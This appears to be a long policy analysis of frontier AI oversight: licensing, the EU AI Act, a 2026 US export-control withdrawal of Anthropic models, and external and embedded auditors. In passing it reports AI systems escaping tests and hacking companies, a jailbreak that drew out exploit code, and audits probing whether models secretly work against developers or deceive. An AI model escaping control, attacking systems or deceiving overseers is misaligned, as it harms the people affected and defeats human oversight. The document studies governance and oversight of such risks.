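In the March example, a government biologist has confirmed by the end of April that the model can correct a beginner's failed experiments, and the developer still plans to publish the weights in May. In 2023 neither Britain nor the United States had a law covering this situation. Britain's institute could warn the company and ministers. Biden's order let the Commerce Department demand test results, but it gave no official the authority to block a model's release.

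Some regulators had older powers that also covered AI. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it added privacy notices and age checks. The authority could act because its complaint fell under privacy law, which it could not have used against a chatbot for giving useful advice on growing pathogens.

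### From advice to permission

Anderljung and colleagues described powers that governments could adopt, from encouraging voluntary standards to requiring developers to get a licence before training a model. Stronger powers require officials to make judgements earlier and to know more when they do.

| Power | What triggers it | What the developer must show | What the regulator decides | Expertise required |
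|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standard | The developer chooses to adopt it | Nothing, or its own statement | What to recommend | Researchers who can design good tests |
| Certification | The developer applies | Records and results that meet the standard | Which assessors to recognise | Auditors who can tell a careful test from a poor one |
| Binding rules with fines | The model meets a legal definition | Compliance, when asked | Whether the developer broke a rule, and the penalty | Investigators, lawyers and testers |
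| Licence to release | The developer plans a release | Evidence that the risks are acceptable | Whether that evidence is good enough | Testers and specialists who can work to a deadline |
| Licence to train | The developer plans a large training run | Security measures and a forecast of the risks | Whether to allow a model that does not exist yet | Security experts and people who can predict abilities |

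A voluntary standard might recommend that the March developer connect specialist biology tools to its model before testing it. The developer could ignore the advice, but governments can discourage this, for instance by buying AI for sensitive work only from companies that follow the standard. With certification, an outside assessor checks whether a developer meets the standard, and customers can ask to see the certificate, but a developer that expects to fail can decide not to apply.

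Binding rules let a regulator demand documents, inspect offices and punish violations. Anderljung and colleagues took several examples of penalties from finance, where regulators publish the names of offenders, impose fines and, in serious cases, bar people from running public companies.

Some binding rules let the regulator judge little beyond whether a developer followed its own commitments. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they have published, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the state has no general power to reject a framework for being too weak. If the March developer's framework never mentioned specialist tools, the company might be able to release the weights without violating it.

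Fines also come after the event, which limits how well they deter. If the maximum fine is 3% of annual revenue and a company thinks it has a one-in-four chance of paying it, the expected fine is 0.75% of revenue, or less than three days' sales. A company with a rival about to launch might lose more than that by waiting. Bad publicity and lawsuits would add to the cost, but no penalty could retrieve the weights.

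If a developer needs a licence to release a model, officials decide before the release, and the developer must produce the evidence. Officials can also approve a release with conditions. In the scheme that Anderljung and colleagues suggested, a developer could release a model freely if assessors found no severe risk. If the findings were uncertain, officials might restrict who could receive the weights and watch for new evidence for about a year. A model with some severe risks but also safe uses would need strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers. The developer would not release a model whose severe risks it could not reliably reduce, and would consider deleting it.

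The March model probably belongs with those that have both severe risks and safe uses, since it could help researchers with experiments. Its developer might get permission to offer it through an API to laboratories it had checked, but not to publish the weights.

Requiring permission before training is more unusual. Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons to consider it: thieves can steal a model before its release, developers use models internally long before the public sees them, and some companies may never release their best models. There are precedents in other fields. American builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate before flying them, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

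Approval before sale already works for some AI. By early 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates the agency's accountability as strong because it reviews evidence before sale, collects reports of harm afterwards and can withdraw its approval. But most of these devices perform one narrow task, such as finding a tumour on a scan, so reviewers know what to measure. The agency had not authorised any generative AI device by early 2025. A frontier model has thousands of possible uses, and its developer cannot list them all in an application.

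### The 2023 case for licensing

The best-known call for licensing came from the industry. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of ability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards that tested for specific dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises OpenAI, suggested a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM argued instead that governments should regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk.

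The two senators who led the hearing saw problems with creating a new agency. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, warned that companies would outmaneuver it unless it had enough money and scientific expertise. Josh Hawley, a Republican, said that agencies are often captured by the industries they regulate, and asked why Congress should not just let people sue AI companies.

In September they published a framework that combined both ideas. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To keep a licence, they would have to test models before release, manage risks and report incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow conflict-of-interest rules. People harmed by AI could also sue. The framework was an outline for legislation, and Congress did not enact it.

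Licensing had some support outside the industry too. Anderljung and colleagues cited an April survey in which 70% of Americans favoured government approval of certain AI systems before release, though an earlier poll had found only 52%. They also quoted Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, who wanted developers to guarantee the security of powerful models before deploying them.

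The paper was more cautious than Altman's testimony. It argued that licensing was justified only for the most dangerous activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker rules seemed inadequate. It warned that requiring licences for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. Blumenthal and Hawley, by contrast, named GPT-4 as an example of what their framework would cover.

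### What a regulator needs first

A licensing officer needs a standard to judge a model against. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted governments to invest early in safety standards and in the tests that would make them precise. A rule that a model must not "significantly assist" a biological attack is of little use until someone specifies which tasks count, which tools testers should connect to the model and how much help is too much.

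Governments would need to revise the requirements regularly, with technical advice, because both the models and the tests would change. They would also need staff who could question a developer's evidence. Without such staff, a regulator is more open to capture and less able to enforce its rules.

None of this was in place in 2023. UK AISI still considers the science too immature to certify that a model is safe, but a regulator could require a specified set of tests and refuse a licence if they revealed a danger, without claiming that a model that passed was harmless. In the March example, officials would have enough evidence in April to refuse the licence.

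### Objections and replies

Many people thought it was too early for any binding rules. In a speech the week before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak asked how governments could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and said that Britain would not rush to regulate. Anderljung and colleagues shared part of this concern, fearing that premature rules could become hard to change and burden research that might make AI safer.

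Rules on new technology often rely on a measurable stand-in for what lawmakers care about, such as a computing threshold. When the technology changes, the stand-in may no longer track that concern, a problem the Institute for Law & AI calls "governance misspecification".

Lawmakers can write the basic duty into the statute and let an agency update the technical details. People tend to underestimate fast growth, so a government that waits until it fully understands frontier AI may end up legislating for models that developers have already replaced. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, gives the example of the International Energy Agency, which repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year.

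Altman's support for licensing made some people suspicious. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in June 2023 that licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies that could afford to comply. If most products then relied on the same few models, a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it. They also thought licensing would fail to keep capable models from malicious groups, because the cost of building one was falling and these groups would eventually be able to train their own.

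Supporters replied that governments could set the threshold high enough to exempt almost everyone. Altman told the senators that new rules should not hold back small companies or open-source projects. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulation could strengthen incumbents, and suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply. A high threshold protects start-ups, but as training becomes cheaper, a dangerous model may fall below it. A licence might then only delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but an extra year or two could give hospitals and software companies time to prepare.

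The sharpest criticism came from people who develop or use open models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, had given feedback on the Anderljung paper and published a long reply in July 2023. He compared a foundation model to a computer or a pen, which can be used for almost anything. Nobody can guarantee that such a tool will never do harm, so he thought a safety requirement for the model itself would in practice forbid open release and shift power to the few companies and governments with full access. He wanted governments to regulate what people do with models instead.

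CDT, a digital rights group, later told a federal agency that open models were likely to bring many kinds of benefits (CDT, 2024). Much of its argument compared them to open-source software, which programmers have shared and improved for three decades. The analogy is good for most models but weaker for one like the March model, because programmers can fix a flaw in shared software with an update, while nobody can update the copy of a model on a criminal's computer.

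Laws against misuse also do little to deter someone who is willing to start an epidemic. Anderljung and colleagues proposed that a model's ability should count as dangerous only if it significantly raises the risk above what it would be without the model. This test would protect most open models from restriction. For example, a regulator would have no reason to restrict a model for repeating what is in a textbook.

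A national licensing system also cannot stop a foreign developer from releasing a model. American officials could test Z.ai's GLM-5.2, for example, but could not have required the Chinese company to apply for permission to release it. Within the United States, the law on open models is unsettled. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech, and *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections in case they do.

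Neel Guha and colleagues at Stanford and other institutions raised a more practical objection in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (November 2023). They examined whether existing institutions could make disclosure, registration, licensing and audits work, and concluded that each policy might fail to meet its own goal or interfere with another. Licensing, for example, could make AI safer but reduce competition. It would also require agreed standards and technical expertise that the government lacked. They recommended that governments first learn more about the risks, partly by collecting reports of harm.

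This is close to what Anderljung and colleagues said about preconditions, and the two papers differ mostly in emphasis. Guha and colleagues gave the better account of what governments could do in 2023. But they left open what a government should do if it found a serious danger before its institutions were ready, and the United States faced a version of that question in 2026.

### The European Union

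The EU's AI Act sets binding rules, enforced with fines. Developers do not need permission to train or release general-purpose models, but they have to report the largest ones and manage the risks.

The European Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. It can require a developer to hand over documents, and if these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model through an API or for its source code. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

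The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. Developers can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

The Act gave companies time to prepare. Its duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not use its enforcement powers over them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By December 2026 the Commission had been able to use these powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge how it will use them.

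In the March example, the AI Office could learn of a sufficiently large model before its release and demand to see how the developer had tested it. But the office would have little time in the eight weeks before May to request documents, evaluate the model and make a formal decision. Recalling the model would do little once people had downloaded the weights.

Staffing may be a greater limit than the law. The Commission said in 2025 that the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but they also fund research, promote the use of AI and help to apply the rest of the Act. UK AISI has about as many people but concentrates on testing and research.

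### Britain

Britain built up its testing and left legislation for later. In February 2024 Sunak's government said that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI, once the risks were better understood. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. After Labour won the July election, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, included a commitment to seek suitable legislation.

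Ministers said they would turn the companies' voluntary promises on testing into legal duties and give UK AISI more independence from government. They then postponed the bill to do this, partly to avoid diverging from the Trump administration and partly because of a copyright dispute with artists and publishers. Parliament had still not passed it by December 2026, so UK AISI had no legal right to examine a model or power to delay its release.

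The institute still has some influence on releases. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, UK AISI was among the testers who together spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A developer that wants to fix its model has good reason to use such results. The proposed law would matter most if a developer refuses to take part in testing or disputes the findings.

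### The United States in June 2026

The Trump administration had long opposed licensing. In May 2026 the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch the president sign an order on AI and cybersecurity that disclaimed any mandatory power. It called off the signing after a few last-minute phone calls (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, to help develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners",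 whom the company and the government select together. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or preclearance.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order's 30-day period comes before a model's release to trusted partners, though press reports often described it as a review before public release. It adds that the order sets no limit on how long those partners can have a model to themselves. The order also does not define a trusted partner. The article also notes that a compulsory scheme would have needed a statute, and that the order invokes none.

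#### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week after the order, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreign employees in Anthropic's own offices. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

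Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models found the same flaws, and every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. If so, the method would fail the test that Anderljung and colleagues proposed, because attackers could get the same results elsewhere.

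Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it did publish its reasons. The government published no technical assessment to compare with them. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had responded recklessly to the problem and that the administration no longer trusted it (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that it was unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy officials. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon method more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Anthropic had also promised to give the government computing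 power for its tests and earlier access to important new models.

#### The legal basis

Commerce relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). One is part of a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence for particular exports. Officials can do this in a confidential letter, without first writing a general rule.

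Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two weaknesses in how Commerce applied an export regulation to Fable. The regulation concerns military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China, but Commerce applied it to foreign nationals from all countries. It is also doubtful that typing a question into a chatbot counts as receiving an export. Inside the United States, the law treats a foreigner's access as an export only if the company "releases" technology to them, and a user of Fable never sees its weights or code.

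Commerce could reply that someone who collects enough answers can train an imitation of the model. But under the rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic and considered the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. A legal technology company sued the government over the directive on 23 June.

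### Did this amount to licensing?

On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch. In early August officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order required, but they did not publish it.

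Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together created a licensing system. He writes that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it. Companies cooperate because they saw what happened to Anthropic. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare in October 2026, Conner observes that outsiders still do not know which models the framework covers or who has access to it.

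The best evidence for his view comes from the administration. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path (S&P Global, 2026). That warning makes the path hard to call voluntary. While the controls on Anthropic were still in place, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* also described them as effectively creating a licensing regime.

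The word "licensing" is partly misleading, however, because AI developers faced the restriction without the usual protections. A bank or drug company applying for a licence normally knows what it must prove, receives a formal decision and can appeal. AI developers also had no general legal duty to wait for approval, so a company confident in its lawyers could have released a model and challenged Commerce to respond. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because officials acted arbitrarily and only after the release.

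### Power without published criteria

Anthropic complied with the June directive within hours, which shows that a government can act very quickly when it has legal power and the developer controls its own model. If Fable 5 really had given criminals a new way into hospital networks, that speed would have been valuable, and waiting for a public consultation would have been foolish. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

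Without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials stopped a serious danger or overreacted to a minor one. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company would halt almost all new releases. Other developers could not tell which flaw would lead to a ban. Some people suspected retaliation because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and officials had no written standard to cite in response.

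The government also showed the lack of preparation that Guha and colleagues had warned about. Kessler told the committee that his bureau had evaluated the risks, but when members asked whether it had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of CAISI, another part of the department. He also said the letter had not needed the review by other departments that an ordinary export licence receives. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and hired too few experts. In comments to Politico that PYMNTS quoted, he called the approval process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

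One of the main objections to licensing in 2023 was that it could protect incumbents, and unclear criteria can do the same. Just Security noted that a law firm was already urging companies to approach federal agencies early and position themselves to become trusted partners. Large developers can afford this and may already know the officials. A start-up might find it easier to meet a published standard, even a demanding one, than to build those relationships.

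Some secrecy is reasonable, since the test questions need protection. But the NSA currently leads in setting the threshold and also decides which models have crossed it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres that already hold security clearances could check the NSA's work without revealing the tests. The criteria for trusted partners need much less secrecy, so NIST would publish them.

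Anthropic and its partners have started drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks, which would address part of the problem. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon method would presumably score low on the first measure. Governments could use the scale to decide when to intervene, but they should check it carefully because the companies it would restrain are writing it.

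Congress could also write the power into law. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner would give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, but would require public disclosure and let the courts review the decision. In July 2026, after an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked a start-up, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down models after a catastrophic incident (TechRepublic, *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, 2026).

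Neither that bill nor the June directive would solve the problem in the March example unless officials acted before May. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer switch the model off, as it could if the model ran only on its own computers. Export law may not help either, because it exempts software that is already widely available. To stop this release, officials would need the power to act on a test result before anyone had been harmed.

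Britain has testers who could produce that result, but they would have to persuade the developer to wait. If it refused, ministers could only appeal to the company or warn the public. American officials might be able to force a delay by sending another letter like the one to Anthropic. If they had already published what kinds of findings would lead them to send one, they would have a better chance of defending the letter in court and convincing other developers that it was fair.

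## Who is responsible for what: governments, developers and outside auditors

Officials can act on a danger only if somebody has looked for it and told them about it. On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, leaders of ten countries, the European Union and the main AI companies tried to agree on who should look for dangers and report them. China, which had signed the summit's declaration, was not among them.

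The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a short statement by the summit's chair, sets out how developers and governments divided responsibility. Developers would devise and run safety tests, reduce the risks and fix vulnerabilities. Governments took responsibility for the overall framework, including standards. They also recognised their growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluated the models developed in their countries, before and after release, and planned to invest in public testing.

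### What the Bletchley statement left open

The governments accepted a role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", wording that leaves open who would do them. The evaluator could be a government institute, an accounting firm or a consultant hired by the developer. The evaluations also had to fit each country's existing laws, and in 2023 no British or American law required external evaluations.

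Nobody agreed to pay for the tests either. Governments planned to invest in their own testing "depending on their circumstances", but testing a particular model also costs money. The testers need computing power and specialists, and the developer has to set up secure access and take engineers away from other work.

No participant gained power over releases, so developers still decided by default whether to release a model. Governments planned to share test results with other countries where a company would deploy the model, if they could do so safely. But there was no procedure for a failed test, and neither the developer nor any government had to act on a bad result.

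### What companies had already promised

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised internal and external red-teaming before release, protection for unreleased model weights, and public reports on what their models could and could not do. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so they did not cover GPT-4. Each company chose its own outside testers and decided what to do about their findings.

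Some companies went further by writing scaling policies, which specify what a developer will do as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It borrowed the idea of biosafety levels from laboratories that handle pathogens. More dangerous models would need stronger security and stricter safeguards, and Anthropic would pause if these were not ready. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from low to critical in four areas, including cybersecurity. The company could release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards in place. OpenAI's leaders would make that decision, and its board could reverse it.

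Under these policies, the company decides whether to release a model, and a failed test leads to better safeguards or a pause. The Bletchley statement covered neither matter. But the company also sets the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results, and it can rewrite the policy if it becomes inconvenient.

Participants in Roundtable 5 at the Bletchley summit, chaired by Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, concluded that company policies were "just the baseline" and did not replace government standards and regulation. According to the UK government's summary, they wanted companies to improve their policies within months rather than years, and they wanted standard tests from trusted third parties such as the new safety institutes.

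### The burden of proof

Roundtable 8, on the role of scientists, concluded that the burden of proof on safety "should remain with the vendors of AI" and that scientists should design the tests. Despite the word "remain", vendors did not carry this burden in 2023, since none had to prove a model was safe before releasing it.

The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive. After 50 failures in a row, for example, the March model could still have a success rate of almost 6%. If the developer has to show that the model is safe, it keeps the weights private and runs more tests. If officials have to show that the model is dangerous, the developer can publish the weights in May.

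Making developers prove that their models are safe makes sense because they know the most about those models and profit from releasing them. But requiring literal proof would stop every release, because nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is safe. A workable rule would need an agreed standard of evidence, as licensing would, and someone other than the developer to check that evidence. Several parties could do the checking.

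### Developers test themselves

A developer can examine its own model more thoroughly than anyone else. It has the weights, the training data and the engineers who built the model, and it can start testing during training. It can also fix a problem as soon as it finds one, and taxpayers do not have to pay for the testing. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but it describes their work as a supplement to its own evaluations.

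A company with a launch date has reasons to accept weak evidence that its model is safe. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its Claude Opus 4.6 model automating research. The nonprofit METR, called ARC Evals in 2023, reviewed the argument with access to some unpublished material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Much of the argument relied on a survey of how people used the model, but the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

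METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model. But Anthropic had reached the right answer for poor reasons, and the same method could produce a wrong answer about a later model.

A second disagreement, in the autumn, concerned a threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Under self-testing, the company itself decides whether such a threshold has been crossed, and the warning is useful only if that decision comes early.

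### The state tests

A government institute does not depend on developers for its income, can use classified knowledge about weapons, and answers to elected politicians. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Merlin Stein and colleagues compared auditing in nine high-risk fields and made a detailed case for state testing. They recommended that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings, because the information is sensitive, mistakes could do great harm, and developers' claims are expensive to verify. They thought private auditors under public oversight could handle more routine work, such as checking a company's security or testing a model through its ordinary interface.

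Stein and colleagues estimated that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees for this, as in nuclear safety. The UK AISI comes closest to that scale but has no legal right to examine a model.

That weakness became clear in September 2026, when Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute for testing (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Anthropic had worked with the institute for years and had let it test earlier models, so a less cooperative company could certainly decline too. Later that month, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited four developers to give evidence. In *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), it listed possible questions, including whether companies should decide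 for themselves which models need independent testing or whether the law should require it.

A legal right to test would solve the access problem but leave the risk of political interference. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and will erode their ability to act as neutral technical overseers. It therefore proposes that the government supervise private auditors.

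### Private auditors under state supervision

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed one version of this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while an industry that regulates itself does not answer to voters. Their solution was to separate the goal from the method:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, for instance that a model must not significantly help a beginner make a biological weapon.
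2. It licenses private regulators that can show they have a good way to achieve that outcome.
3. Every developer the law covers must buy the services of one of these regulators.
4. The government checks the private regulators' results and can take away their licences.

Private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and they could pay salaries that governments cannot. Officials would still have to judge whether a regulator was achieving the goal. This is hard for catastrophes that have never happened, because a regulator with lax tests and one with excellent tests might both report no disasters for ten years.

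*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed recent proposal. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it guards its weights, uses models internally and makes safety decisions. They point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. An audit's conclusion would expire when the facts behind it changed, for example after a major update.

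Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. This level matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for all frontier AI. At the second, auditors see more non-public information and take less on trust. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. The top level would require auditors to rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important, which no audit available today can do. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if governments adopted the idea, but working there also means they know the practical obstacles.

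The main weakness of outside auditing is that auditors depend on the companies they audit for income. If an auditing firm earns all its income in equal fees from five frontier developers, losing one would cut that income by 20%, and few other developers could replace it. A harsh report could therefore lead to layoffs at the firm. Accounting had a similar problem. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron than from auditing its books. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies.

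Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, with standards subject to government approval. They also suggest cooling-off periods and public disclosure of financial ties. The Federation of American Scientists proposal addresses the source of the problem more directly by having a federal clearinghouse accredit auditors, fund the system through industry fees and assign an auditor to each audit, so developers could not choose a lenient one. But the fee would be opt-in, so the companies that most need an audit might not join.

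### Assessors inside the company

Outside testers have traditionally examined a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks. In July 2026, an OpenAI system escaped and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The escape arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where employees use the model. Testers who only prompt the model will not learn this.

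An embedded assessor works inside an AI developer for weeks or months, looks at internal records and talks to staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why a developer might want this. The developer cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but it can show the evidence to outsiders and let them publish their conclusions.

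Anthropic likened these assessors to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. The assessors have similar access but less power. American bank examiners work for government agencies, which can order a bank to change what it does, and the law requires banks to show examiners their records. An AI company decides which assessors to invite and how long they can stay.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

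Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six people from METR "employee-like access". They received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information from their reports, but it cannot veto publication (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic also uses two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish.

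Sam Altman had promised on 12 September that OpenAI would offer employee-like access too. Ten days later the company published principles for outside assessments. They included time for a developer to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

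- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in its largest training run based on rewards.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation.
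- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

The terms differ in ways that affect how much the public will learn:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member |
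| What can the assessor see? | Much of what an employee can | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| What can the company keep out of the report? | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, and employees' remarks that nobody has confirmed | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| Who publishes? | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce |
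| Can the assessor reveal that redactions affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rule on employees' remarks from Apollo's terms. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from office rumours, but it also gives the company some control over its employees' testimony.

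Transluce's terms are stricter. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and it will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment from OpenAI apart from the use of computing, equipment and a workspace. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, so at least some people outside the company's management will see the parts withheld from the public.

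Critics thought OpenAI had fallen well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees the company hasn't approved. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such work, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz agreed that the pledge remained unfulfilled but welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to make them.

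The more complete assessment by Transluce, promised for early 2027, gives OpenAI a chance to show that it meant what it said. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that assessors' expertise and the repeatability of their tests matter as well as their access. Without an agreed method, even a team that can read every message may produce a report that no other team can check.

### What METR could not publish

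The first large report from inside Anthropic shows how these terms work in practice. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on computing, employee numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

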